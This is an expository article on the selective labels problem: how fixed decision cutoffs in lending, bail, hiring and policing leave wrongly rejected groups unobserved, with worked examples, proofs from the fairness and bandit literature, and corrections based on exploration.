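# Selective Labels: How Fixed Decision Cutoffs Can Preserve Past Bias, and What Exploration Costs

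## What selective labels are

A bank eventually finds out whether an applicant repays a loan, but only if it grants the loan. If it refuses, the applicant might have defaulted or might have been a good borrower whom the bank misjudged, and the bank's records look the same in both cases. They show an application and a refusal but no repayment history, because there was no loan to repay. Hand and Henley, who reviewed the credit industry's attempts to get round this gap in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), wrote that the status of rejected applicants "will never be known".

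The closest available evidence of how a refused applicant would have repaid is their record on a loan from another lender. A credit bureau may hold that record, and some lenders buy such records. Nguyen (2016), in *Reject inference in application scorecards*, lists the weaknesses of this substitute. The lender has to assume that default on one product is equivalent to default on another, the records are expensive and uneven in quality, and refused applicants with no bureau file are probably not a random sample of all those refused. Outcomes can also be missing for most applicants. The French consumer finance bank whose 2013 applications Nguyen studied had rejected 142,571 of 198,587 based on their scores, and it had no information on how any of those rejected would have repaid.

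In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when a decision maker observes the outcome only for people who received a particular decision. For example, a lender can observe repayment only for people who got a loan.

The worry is older than the name. Lenders began to discuss it in the 1970s, when they were building statistical scores to predict repayment from application forms; Nguyen points to papers of 1977 by Chandler and Coffman and by Avery. Later writers credit an early correction, which counts each accepted applicant more heavily so as to stand in for similar rejected ones, to Hsia (1978), in *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in a law journal. Methods of this family go by the name of reject inference. Medical researchers met the same difficulty separately. As *Target Recoverability under Selective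 Labels* (2026) recounts, Begg and Greenes described in 1983 how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they chose to send for a definitive examination, which medicine calls verification bias. The present name comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) wanted to compare algorithms with human judges and found that the outcomes on file were "a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". (They also proposed a way round this, called contraction, which relies on differences between one decision maker and another.)

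The same structure turns up well outside lending:

- **Bail.** A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the defendant goes free in the meantime.
- **Hiring.** An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires.
- **Medical testing.** A hospital confirms a disease only in patients for whom a doctor orders the test.
- **Policing.** Police discover crimes only in the areas where their commanders send them.
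- **Tax audits.** A tax authority learns what a return left out only if it audits the return.

"Acceptance" means whichever decision reveals the outcome, such as releasing a defendant or auditing a taxpayer. One person does not always control that decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail that the defendant then fails to pay, so the outcome is not observed even though the judge never ordered detention outright.

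### Why a cutoff is the natural rule

A decision rule, called a "policy" in the technical literature, takes what the decision maker knows about a person and returns a decision, or a probability of each decision. A deterministic rule always gives the same decision to people with the same features. The most common deterministic rule is a threshold rule, which accepts everyone whose predicted chance of success reaches a cutoff and rejects everyone else.

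Comparing decision rules requires a payoff for each outcome. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) adapted the standard payoff from earlier work on fairness. It has one parameter, a cost *c* between 0 and 1. Accepting a person who succeeds yields 1 − *c*, accepting a person who fails yields −*c*, and rejecting a person yields 0. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) explains that for a lender, success means earning interest and failure means losing some or all of the principal. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so a lender that gains 30 on a good loan and loses 70 on a bad one has *c* = 0.7.

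Suppose now that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of success, *p*. The expected payoff from accepting the applicant is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*) = *p* − *c*.

Accepting an applicant yields *p* − *c* on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds *c*, negative when *p* is below *c*, and zero when they are equal. The total payoff is the sum over applicants, so the lender does best by accepting everyone whose *p* is at least *c*. Any other rule either rejects someone who would raise the expected total or accepts someone who lowers it. Lotteries do not help, because accepting a person with probability *q* yields *q*(*p* − *c*) on average, which is largest at *q* = 1 when *p* exceeds *c* and at *q* = 0 when *p* is below *c*. A lender that must treat two groups equally by some statistical measure, such as equal acceptance rates, still does best with cutoffs, though the cutoff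 may differ between the groups; Kilbertus and colleagues take this result from Corbett-Davies and co-authors.

So the cutoff is no mere habit of lazy institutions. If predictions were perfect it would be the right rule.

"Perfect" here means that the lender knows each person's true chance of repaying, but not whether they will repay. At *c* = 0.7, the best rule rejects everyone with a true chance of 0.6, even though six in ten of them would have repaid. Those six are wrongly rejected in the literal sense, but a lender with the same information could not have accepted them without expecting a loss. A better model could have prevented the rejection of people whose true chance is 0.8 but whose predicted chance is 0.6.

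The payoff is zero for every rejection, right or wrong, although Wei supposes that rejection generally leaves the applicant worse off. Kilbertus and colleagues and Wei both observe that nobody can compute a penalty for each good applicant rejected, because it depends on an outcome that never happened. A fixed penalty for every rejection is possible, but it only moves the cutoff.

### What the lender's records contain

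Real lenders work with estimates of each applicant's chance of repaying, and a cutoff makes overestimates easier to detect than underestimates. If a model predicts 0.8 for someone whose true chance is 0.6, that person gets the loan. When the model makes this mistake often, defaults accumulate and the lender can notice the problem. But someone with a true chance of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.6 is denied the loan, so the lender never sees evidence of the error.

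A decision rule's induced data are the labeled data it generates. Each kind of person appears in them in proportion to its share of applicants multiplied by its probability of acceptance. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants have high scores and 400 have low scores. A lender that accepts all the high scorers and a tenth of the low scorers gets 640 repayment records. Only 40 of these, about 6%, are for low scorers, who made up 40% of applicants. With a hard cutoff between the two groups, the lender would have no repayment records for low scorers.

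Historical bias, meaning an error or prejudice in past decisions that shaped which outcomes the lender recorded, gets into a model this way. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of a racist initial policy that rejects everyone from one demographic group. The lender then has no repayment data on that group, and a model trained on everyone else is not guaranteed to predict sensibly for it. They also prove that retraining under deterministic rules can leave such a mistake in place no matter how long the retraining continues.

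### Three problems that are easy to confuse

A model trained on accepted people may be wrong about everybody else, though the damage is sometimes slight. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used an unusual set of 12,208 British applicants from 1997, whose repayment could be observed even where the lender's scorecard would normally have rejected them. Crook and Banasik fitted one model to the people the scorecard would have accepted and another to all kinds of applicants, then tested both on a fresh sample of the whole population. The model built on accepted people classified 71.74% correctly, and the other 72.13%. The loss was small, but the scorecard would have accepted about two thirds of these applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that the loss grows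 as the lender accepts a smaller share, so I would not expect the British figure to apply to a lender like the French bank.

Measured accuracy is far more misleading. When Crook and Banasik tested the model built on accepted people on other accepted people, as a lender ordinarily would, it classified 76.19% correctly, but with the same cutoff it classified only 70.83% of all applicants correctly. (The 71.74% above assumes a cutoff chosen with knowledge of the whole population, which a lender would not have. Most of the model's real shortfall came from the badly placed cutoff rather than from its coefficients.) Accepted people are the ones an earlier rule rated safest, so a test on them leaves out the harder cases. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, an estimate based on accepted applicants was that about 1.4% of the loans a new model would approve would go bad, while the true rate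 was about 21%. Their real data, from a firm making small loans in Spain, show that the two populations can differ widely. Of the accepted applicants, 39% went badly into arrears, against 66% in a sample that the firm had approved at random. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the system one hopes to improve.

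A lender may also have no outcome data at all for some kinds of applicants. The usual statistical correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each observed outcome by one over its probability of being observed. If a lender accepted 50 of the 200 applicants in some score band, each of the 50 counts four times. But if it accepted none of them, there are no outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail under selective labels for this kind of reason, even when the decision makers used only recorded information. These gaps can occur even where applicants are common. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one of the features, the range in which applicants were most common.

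A model still produces a prediction for such people. Logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, extends its fitted curve into the region without data, while models built from decision trees cannot continue a trend beyond the values in their training data. Their predictions may differ sharply there, and the lender has no outcomes to use in choosing between them.

### Recorded and unrecorded reasons

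Whether accepted people can stand in for rejected ones depends on how the decisions were made. If a bank has always decided by one scorecard alone, selection depends only on recorded features, and among applicants with the same features, acceptance carries no further information about repayment. Statisticians call this "missing at random", even though the decisions are not random.

Now suppose that loan officers can overrule the score. Kozodoi and colleagues mention that staff may manually reject applicants who have a County Court Judgment, a British court order that typically concerns an unpaid debt, even though the model has no field for such judgments. Take 100 applicants who look identical in the bank's data. The officers reject 40 because of court judgments and accept 60, of whom 54 repay, so the recorded repayment rate is 90%. If only 20 of the rejected 40 would have repaid, the true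 rate for people who look like this is 74%, and more data on accepted applicants will not correct the estimate. The rejected applicants' outcomes are "missing not at random" because selection depends on something outside the record that is also related to the outcome. If the officers had instead rejected the 40 because of their accents, and accent had nothing to do with repayment, the 90% estimate would have held for them too, although the bank would have lost good customers through prejudice.

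The two situations are hard to tell apart from the bank's files alone, because the files don't contain the facts that would settle the question. The institution's procedures offer some guidance. Kozodoi and colleagues judged that their Spanish data lay closer to selection on recorded features, partly because the lender's approvals were automated. Such selection is much harder to assume for a bail judge, who watches the defendant in court. Records can also become incomplete later, for instance when a privacy law bars a lender from using a feature that its old scorecard relied on.

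Full automation does not solve the problem. When a bank applies a strict cutoff to a recorded score, it selects only on recorded features, so no accepted applicant shares the features of a rejected one. A formula fitted to accepted applicants can still predict outcomes below the cutoff if it correctly describes how features relate to outcomes on both sides. In that case, as Kozodoi and colleagues note, logistic regression needs no correction. But only outcomes from below the cutoff could confirm that the formula is correct there. The bank does have the features of rejected applicants, but Hand and Henley concluded that these are of no help without further assumptions.

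The direct way to get those outcomes is to accept some people whom the current estimates would reject. Deciding partly in order to learn is called exploration. A lender that applies a fixed cutoff to its current predictions only exploits, meaning that it decides only by what it already believes is best. An exploring rule gives every kind of applicant a nonzero chance of being accepted. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this does not strictly require a lottery, since accepting every *n*th applicant would also work. With *c* at 0.7, accepting an applicant whose predicted chance of repaying is 0.6 carries an expected loss of 0.1, and the lender has to take that risk before it can find out whether the prediction was wrong.

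## Proofs that a fixed cutoff cannot correct its own wrong rejections

Suppose a bank breaks even on a group of customers when 70% of them repay. It keeps lending to the group only while at least 70% of its past loans there have been repaid, and it has made ten so far. If the group's true repayment rate is 80%, the bank should keep lending. But six or fewer of the ten borrowers will repay with a probability of about 12%, and then the bank stops. Because it makes no more loans to the group, its record there stays below 70%, and it never starts lending to them again.

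If the true rate is 60%, the bank should stop. The chance that seven or more of the ten repay anyway is about 38%, so at first this mistake is about three times as likely as the other. But the bank then keeps lending, and each new loan adds to the record. In the long run the share of borrowers who repay settles near 60%, so the bank sees that it is losing money and stops.

Excess optimism, the more common mistake, therefore corrects itself over time, because it leads to loans whose outcomes lower the estimate. Excess pessimism is rarer but persists, because rejected applicants produce no loan outcomes that could raise the estimate.

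Checking more often makes the bank more likely to stop lending to the good group. If exactly seven of the first ten borrowers repaid and the eleventh defaults, the repayment rate falls to 64% and lending ends. A bank that checks after every loan from the tenth onward has a 16% chance of stopping by the eleventh loan and nearly a 30% chance by the twentieth, although the group deserves credit throughout. A longer opening record greatly reduces this risk. If the first check comes after a hundred loans, the chance that fewer than seventy borrowers have repaid is only about 0.6%. But a bank may never make a hundred loans to a small group, or to one it has only begun to serve.

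With a cutoff of 0.7, an average applicant from the 80% group is worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 to the bank. A bank that stops after ten loans gives up that 0.1 on every later applicant. Since the bank stops this way 12% of the time, its expected loss is 0.012 per applicant, or about 1,200 over 100,000 applicants. Learning theorists define regret as the total loss compared with a decision maker who knew the best rule from the start. They consider a method a failure if its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of decisions, as it does here.

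### An older problem with slot machines and prices

Statisticians and economists call this a bandit problem, after the old slang for a slot machine. A gambler who pulls one of several arms learns only about that arm. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts that Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a monopolist who does not know the demand for a product often faces a similar problem, because the seller learns how customers respond only to the price it charges. Rothschild found that even a seller who follows the best possible long-run plan is not guaranteed to learn the true demand, and may settle on the wrong price forever.

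Rothschild's seller, unlike the bank with ten loans, weighs the value of experiments against their cost. It still stops experimenting, because the cost comes now and the benefit comes later, at a discount. Suppose a bank predicts a 40% repayment rate for some group, and so expects to lose 0.3 on a trial loan. It also sees a 1% chance that the group is profitable, and finding this out would be worth 20 today. Even if the loan were certain to reveal the truth, the expected benefit would be only 0.2, less than the expected loss. The bank sensibly refuses the loan, and if the group is in fact profitable, the bank never finds out.

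A greedy decision maker, who always takes the option that currently looks best, has even less protection. Theorists long assumed that such a decision maker can get stuck on a worse option, but for decades proved it only in special cases. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave the first general proof in *Bandit Social Learning*. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, see how every earlier customer's choice between two products turned out, and then choose for themselves. The usual argument was that customers might get stuck on the worse product because every early trial of the better one went badly, but this quickly becomes very unlikely as the number of early trials grows. Banihashem and colleagues proved that customers are much more likely to get stuck than this argument suggests.

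They also found that pessimism does not help. The chance of failure stays similar when customers mark each product down for uncertainty, whether by a little or a lot. A bank that demands a safety margin before lending to a group with a short record is pessimistic in this sense. A small share of optimists, who give a little-tried product the benefit of the doubt, cuts the losses sharply because everyone else can see how their purchases turned out.

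Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) later identified exactly when greedy learning succeeds or fails in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They define a decoy as a false account of the world whose best option is really inferior but yields exactly the payoff the account predicts. A decision maker who adopts a decoy takes the inferior option and gets the expected payoff, so they see no evidence that the account is false. For problems with finitely many possible accounts, Slivkins and colleagues proved that greedy learning succeeds from any opening data if there is no decoy. If there is one, then from some opening data the learner has a nonzero chance of getting stuck forever. They also give a lower bound on that chance, though it may be very small.

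By this definition, a decoy can keep the bank wrongly rejecting a group but not wrongly lending to it. When the true repayment rate is 80%, the belief that the group repays at 60% is a decoy. It makes rejecting the best option, and rejecting earns 0 whether the belief is true or false, so the bank never gets evidence against it. When the true rate is 60%, lending is the worse option and loses 0.1 per loan on average. Any belief that makes lending the best option predicts a return above the 0 from rejecting, so the bank can detect the mistake from its losses.

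### What the induced data leave open

The bank in these examples knows nothing about its customers except their group. A real lender has many features for each applicant, and outcomes for one kind of person may help it predict outcomes for another. Kilbertus and colleagues studied this richer case. Write *x* for an applicant's features, *y* for the outcome, and π(*x*) for the probability that the current rule accepts someone with features *x*. The induced data then follow the distribution

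P<sub>π</sub>(*x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*) · π(*x*) · P(*x*).

As before, each kind of person appears in proportion (∝) to its share of applicants, P(*x*), times its chance of acceptance, π(*x*). The factor P(*y* | *x*) is the true chance of each outcome for such people. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that decisions depend only on recorded features, so the repayment rates are right wherever the bank has data. But where π(*x*) is zero, the product is zero, whatever the true repayment rate. If two populations differ only in how well the rejected people would repay, the bank's data look the same in both.

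An example shows how much this leaves undecided. Applicants fall into three equally large types. Type A applicants repay 90% of the time, type B 80% and type C 50%. The cutoff is 0.7, so accepting an applicant is worth 0.2 for type A, 0.1 for type B and −0.2 for type C. The bank has so far accepted only type A and now uses its data to compare four rules.

| The new rule accepts | Average payoff in the bank's data | True payoff per applicant |
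|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.000 |
| A, B and C | 0.20 | 0.033 |

All four rules perform equally well on the data, because the data contain only people of type A and every rule accepts them. The four include both the best rule and one that earns nothing.

Kilbertus and colleagues' Proposition 1 is the general form of this example. Suppose that some share of applicants, however small, consists of people whom the best rule would accept and the old rule rejects. Then among the rules that score highest on the induced data, at least one is worse than the best rule. (The paper states the condition through average success rates, but the proof uses this plainer version.)

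The proof uses the fact that the induced data include only people the old rule accepted. A deterministic rule's score on these data therefore depends only on which of those people it accepts. Changing any highest-scoring rule to reject everyone the old rule rejected leaves its score the same, so the changed rule also has the highest score. But it rejects people whom the best rule would accept, so it earns less than the best rule in the real population.

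The words "at least one" mean that another rule with the same score may be the best one, as "A and B" is in the table. The proposition shows that the bank cannot choose between them from its data, and that more data of the same kind would not help. Kilbertus and colleagues gave the lender 10,000 applicants per run in an experiment on credit scores to rule out a small sample as the explanation for the result. Which of the tied rules the bank ends up with depends on how its model treats people unlike any it has accepted.

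### Why retraining does not reopen the door

A bank retrains its model as new outcomes arrive, so the harder question is whether many rounds of retraining reach the best rule in the end. Kilbertus and colleagues describe retraining as an update, which takes the current rule and the data collected so far and returns a new rule. They call an update non-exploring if the new rule accepts nobody whom the old rule would have rejected. (Their formula has the two sets of rejected people the wrong way round. Their explanation in words is right, and the result holds only for that version.)

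Proposition 2 concerns a bank whose first cutoff is too strict. The bank rejects everyone the best rule would reject, and some good applicants as well. A non-exploring update can add people to the rejected group but cannot remove anyone, so the bank still rejects those good applicants after every update. It therefore never reaches the best rule, even though that rule is a cutoff the bank could have chosen.

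The proposition also covers updates that occasionally explore. If the chance of this is at most δ<sub>*t*</sub> at update *t*, the chance that any update so far has explored is at most the sum of the δ<sub>*t*</sub>, so the bank has still missed the best rule with a probability of at least one minus that sum. With a chance of 0.1% per update and four updates a year, this probability is at least 96% after ten years. At this rate, the lower bound falls to zero after a thousand updates. The proposition guarantees a positive probability of permanent failure only if the δ<sub>*t*</sub> for all updates, past and future, add up to less than one.

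Non-exploring updates do not bring the bank closer to the best rule. Everyone it accepts later is someone it accepted at the start, and each of those people was worth accepting. Dropping any of them lowers the payoff or leaves it unchanged, so for a bank that cares only about profit, no later rule is better than the first.

Corollary 3 gives a case in which the chance of exploring is exactly zero. Some learning methods are error-based, meaning that they change their decisions only after making an error on the training data. Kilbertus and colleagues name gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees, as an example. Imagine a cutoff so strict that every single borrower repays. The data then contain no errors, the method changes nothing, the next batch of borrowers is just as safe, and the cutoff stays where it is with probability 1. (As printed, the corollary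 requires that there be no errors in the whole population, which would leave a profit-seeking lender nothing to correct. The proof uses only the data that the rule collects.)

These results cover every deterministic rule, however complicated, because any such rule is equivalent to a cutoff on a model that predicts 1 for the people the rule accepts and 0 for the rest. They do not cover exploring rules. Kilbertus and colleagues' Proposition 4 shows that data from an exploring rule are enough to get as close as one likes to the best payoff.

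The key assumption is that updates do not explore. Real retraining fits it only loosely, because a lender may explore by accident. Every ordinary lender has some defaults on record. These errors are all of one kind, people accepted who should not have been, so corrections for them tend to make the bank stricter. But when a bank refits a model with many features, the weights shift. Income may come to count for less and years in a job for more, and then some people the old model rejected will pass the new one. Methods that estimate probabilities also keep adjusting even when every decision was right, because a prediction of 0.8 for someone who repaid could have been higher.

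### When a model can see past the cutoff

A model that correctly extends what it learns from accepted people to rejected ones does not keep making wrong rejections. Suppose that borrowers with credit scores of 720, 700 and 680 repay at rates of 95%, 90% and 85%, and that the bank has lent to nobody below 680. A straight line through these points predicts repayment rates of 80% at 660, 75% at 640 and 70% at 620. With a cutoff of 70%, the bank starts lending to people with scores as low as 620, although it has no repayment data below 680. This is an exploring update in the sense of Proposition 2, even though the bank does not intend to explore.

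If a bank's model misses a drop in repayment to 50% below a score of 660, the bank makes some bad loans, sees the defaults and stops making them. But if the model predicts such a drop where there is none, the bank makes no loans there and so never sees the repayments that would correct the prediction. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that, with retraining only on accepted people, the damage from a badly shaped model can be as large as the model's settings allow.

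Whether greedy learning can correct its mistakes therefore depends heavily on the form of the model, and making the model more flexible does not solve the problem. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every problem where the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar outcomes, including problems where it sees features before each choice. Greedy learning did better when the learner could use a fixed formula, such as a weighted sum of features, to draw conclusions about people very different from any it had tried. But a formula strict enough to support such conclusions is also more likely to be false.

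### When varied applicants do the exploring

Even a greedy bank learns about many kinds of people if enough variety comes through the door. The mathematics of this belongs to the contextual bandit, a learning problem in which each choice follows a look at a person's features and reveals only the outcome of that choice. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied two options whose payoffs are both weighted sums of the features, with unknown weights. Their main condition, covariate diversity, is that for some fixed λ<sub>0</sub> above zero and every direction *u*,

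λ<sub>min</sub>( E[ *XX*<sup>T</sup> · 1{*X*<sup>T</sup>*u* ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ<sub>0</sub>.

*X* is the list of a person's features, and 1{…} keeps only the people for whom the statement in braces is true. The symbol λ<sub>min</sub> stands for the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, which measures how far people spread out in the direction where they spread least. If we draw any straight boundary through the zero point of the features and keep only the people on one side, they must still spread out in every direction.

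A greedy learner with two options always divides people by a boundary of this kind, wherever its current estimates put it. The condition guarantees that at least a share λ<sub>0</sub>/*x*<sub>max</sub><sup>2</sup> of people falls on each side, where *x*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum length of the feature list. So however wrong its estimates are, the learner keeps using both options on people varied enough for it to estimate every weight accurately. If few people also lie very close to the true boundary, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, which is the best rate any method can achieve.

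The condition holds, for example, when features are spread evenly over a region around zero, or follow a bell curve centered there and cut off at some distance. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it fails when the model contains an intercept, the constant that sets the general level of the predictions. This is a serious restriction for lending. With an intercept, a bank can come to believe that repayment is generally too low for anyone to qualify, leaving no applicants on the accepting side. Without one, if features are measured from their averages, the model must place the average applicant exactly at the break-even point. The condition therefore rules out the error that matters most here, in which the bank becomes so pessimistic that it stops lending.

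Without covariate diversity, a greedy learner may still succeed. Bastani and colleagues prove a minimum probability that it does, which is higher when outcomes are less noisy, when the learner starts with more data and when the better option is better by a wider margin. Each of these conditions makes the learner less likely to drop a good option early, which is the mistake the bank with ten loans made.

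Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, reached a similar conclusion under less favorable assumptions. In their model, an adversary who wants the learner to fail picks the features of every option in every round. Random noise with standard deviation σ then shifts each feature slightly. In lending, each round could be a single loan for which one applicant from each of several groups competes.

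The proof relies on two conditions, both of which follow from the noise. First, the cases the learner chooses must be diverse enough that each choice is informative about every weight. Second, when an option is the best one, there must be a fair chance that it is best by a clear margin, so that a learner with roughly correct estimates will pick it.

If all groups share one model, with a single set of weights, the greedy learner needs no initial data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret over *T* decisions with *d* features is at most about √(*Td*)/σ<sup>2</sup>, so the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero. If each group has its own weights, the learner needs what Kannan and colleagues call a warm start, a number of outcomes from each group before greedy learning begins. That number does not depend on *T*, but it rises as the noise gets weaker. Without a sufficient warm start,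 regret in some simple cases has a fixed probability of growing in proportion to *T*.

*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) later showed that under such diversity the greedy method nearly matches the best regret rate any method could achieve on the same problem. Bastani and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Bietti and co-authors in which greedy learning beat a wide range of other methods on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Greedy learning therefore often succeeds, but a contextual bandit in its general form returns an outcome for every choice, whereas a rejection returns none.

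### When a whole group lies below the cutoff

Suppose the bank predicts a person's chance of repayment as 0.75, plus or minus up to 0.10 for individual features, plus a term *g* for members of a certain group. The true value of *g* is 0, because the group makes no difference, but past prejudice has left the bank with an estimate of −0.10. The bank still lends to members whose individual features add at least 0.05, which gives them predicted chances of 70% to 75%. These borrowers repay at rates of 80% to 85%, so the bank raises its estimate of *g*, lends to more members, and gets more evidence.

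If the estimate starts at −0.20, even the strongest member has a predicted chance of only 0.65, so the bank accepts nobody from the group. Its data then contain no members of the group, and every value of *g* fits the data equally well. The bank therefore never corrects this severe prejudice, although the same method corrects a moderate one.

Several of the conditions for learning without exploration fail here. Accepted applicants do not vary in group membership, so the smallest eigenvalue in the diversity condition is zero. If the group has its own model, the bank has no warm start for it. The random noise that lets the learner succeed in Kannan and colleagues' model has no counterpart here, since chance can slightly change a person's recorded income but not their group membership. Slivkins and colleagues prove a closely related result for linear models. When a feature affects the payoff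 of only one option, and the learner's estimate of its effect is bad enough to rule that option out, the false estimate can be a decoy.

If individual features had no fixed upper limit, a few members of the group would eventually get loans, but this could take a long time. If predictions within the group follow a normal distribution centered four standard deviations below the cutoff, about one member in 30,000 gets a loan.

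*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) describes the same outcome in hiring and calls it perpetual underestimation. Employers first sample workers from every group, then never again hire from one of them, although the groups are equally skilled. If that group supplies 2 of every 20 candidates, the best candidate belongs to it in one round out of ten, and the employer passes that candidate over. The number of such mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

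A bank can at least detect that it is in this position by checking the features of the applicants it accepted, which doesn't require the missing outcomes. Greedy-First, a method by Bastani and colleagues, uses this idea. It decides greedily and keeps checking whether the features of the people who received each option still vary enough in every direction. If they don't, it switches to a method that explores. The check cannot distinguish a group that the bank has misjudged from one that really is a bad risk, because the bank has no borrowers from the group in either case, so Greedy-First starts to explore in both.

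## Models of how the error spreads between groups, places and employers

A police department that patrols where it has found crime before has the same kind of gap in its records as the bank, but the harm is different because the department can repeatedly send officers into a district where crime is no worse than elsewhere.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as draws from an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in the north of a city and a black ball for each one in the south. Every morning the police department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. The department adds another ball of the same color only if the officer discovers a crime.

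If crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each color, the first discovery is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from the north, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the officer goes north with a probability of 2/3. A second discovery there raises this probability to 3/4, and a third raises it to 4/5. The chance that the first three discoveries all come from the same district is 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the officer chose a district each morning by tossing a fair coin.

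As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the mix less, and the share of patrols going north settles at a random level. Starting from one ball of each color, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so in one city out of five a single district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. In general, the long-run share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls, and its average is the starting share. If past prejudice left 30 crimes on record in the north and 10 in the south, the north will on average get 75% of the patrols forever, even though it has no more crime than the south.

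Now suppose an officer who goes north discovers a crime 10% of the time, and one who goes south does so 11% of the time. With patrols split evenly, the south accounts for 52.4% of new discoveries. When it gets 90% of patrols, it accounts for 90.8%. Its share of discoveries always exceeds its share of patrols, so its share of patrols tends to rise, and Ensign and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% with probability 1.

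This can take a long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color and chance favors neither district, the south reaches two thirds of the patrols only after about 20,000 discoveries there and 10,000 in the north. Over any realistic period, the starting record and early luck matter more than a gap of one percentage point.

Whether sending every officer south is a mistake depends on the department's aim. If it wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible, it would send them all there. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that police should go to each district in proportion to its share of crime, which would put 52.4% of officers in the south.

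### Discarding some of the discoveries

The department in this model follows an exploring rule, since each district always has some chance of a visit. It misjudges the districts because it records the crimes officers find but not the visits on which they find nothing. Dividing discoveries by visits would give the true rates of 10% and 11%.

Ensign and colleagues' correction has a similar effect. It filters the data that go into the prediction software and leaves the software unchanged. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other color. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in both places, and the officer goes north on 900 days and south on 100, discovering 90 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. The department keeps about a tenth of the northern records and nine tenths of the southern ones, which leaves about nine of each. Inverse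 propensity weighting would reach the same balance without discarding any records, by counting each northern crime 1/0.9 times and each southern crime ten times.

Both methods need some randomness in where officers go. PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, sent officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime. To test their correction on it, Ensign and colleagues instead chose areas at random, with the odds weighted by the predictions. Under the original ranking, an area that never came near the top would produce no discoveries to reweight.

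Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come from both districts wherever the officer is. The loop persists because discoveries still add extra entries only where the officer goes. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the south 53.6% of patrols if reports and discoveries count equally, and 62% if discoveries carry nine tenths of the weight. These figures assume that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting rates differ, and their correction may fail when they do.

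They also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California. One district had 609 incidents on record and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Proportional patrols would have sent 61% of officers there. Using discoveries alone, the urn came to send practically all of them, while the corrected urn came close to 61%. (In these runs, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, to imitate software that forgets old crimes. This keeps the urn small, so new discoveries count for more and the runaway is faster.)

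### Employers who learn from a common record

In hiring, candidates from different groups compete for the same job, and one employer may learn from another's experience. The perpetual underestimation described earlier comes from *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, by Komiyama and Noda. In their model, a long series of firms each hire one worker, and each firm can see how all earlier hires turned out. The firms fit a separate formula for each group because the same exam score or reference letter may mean different things in different groups. No firm is prejudiced, but the minority's formula is based on fewer hires, so it is more likely to be badly wrong.

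The more majority candidates apply for each job, the less likely the firms are to recover from an underestimate. For example, the only minority candidate might look better than any given majority candidate half the time, even when underrated. With one majority candidate per job, the minority candidate gets half the jobs, and the firms soon learn their mistake. If ten apply, the minority candidate has to look better than all of them, which happens about once in 1,000 rounds.

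Komiyama and Noda prove results that match this intuition. With one candidate from each group, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. With one minority candidate and more than log<sub>2</sub> *N* majority candidates for each of *N* jobs, the chance of perpetual underestimation shrinks very slowly, if at all, as *N* grows, and regret is almost proportional to *N*. Ten majority candidates per job are enough for 1,000 hires, and 20 for a million. (The proof of this second result covers only workers with a single recorded characteristic.)

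Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is a subsidy equal to the gap between the best estimate of a candidate's skill and the highest value consistent with the data. If the estimate is 50 and the highest consistent value is 65, the firm gets 15 for hiring that candidate, which makes the candidate a better choice than a well-understood rival rated at 60. As evidence about the group accumulates, the gap narrows and the payment falls, but the total subsidy still grows with the square root of the number of hires. They therefore propose a hybrid that stops paying once the gap is small enough for learning to continue through the ordinary variety among candidates. Its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires, and regret grows no faster than under the permanent subsidy.

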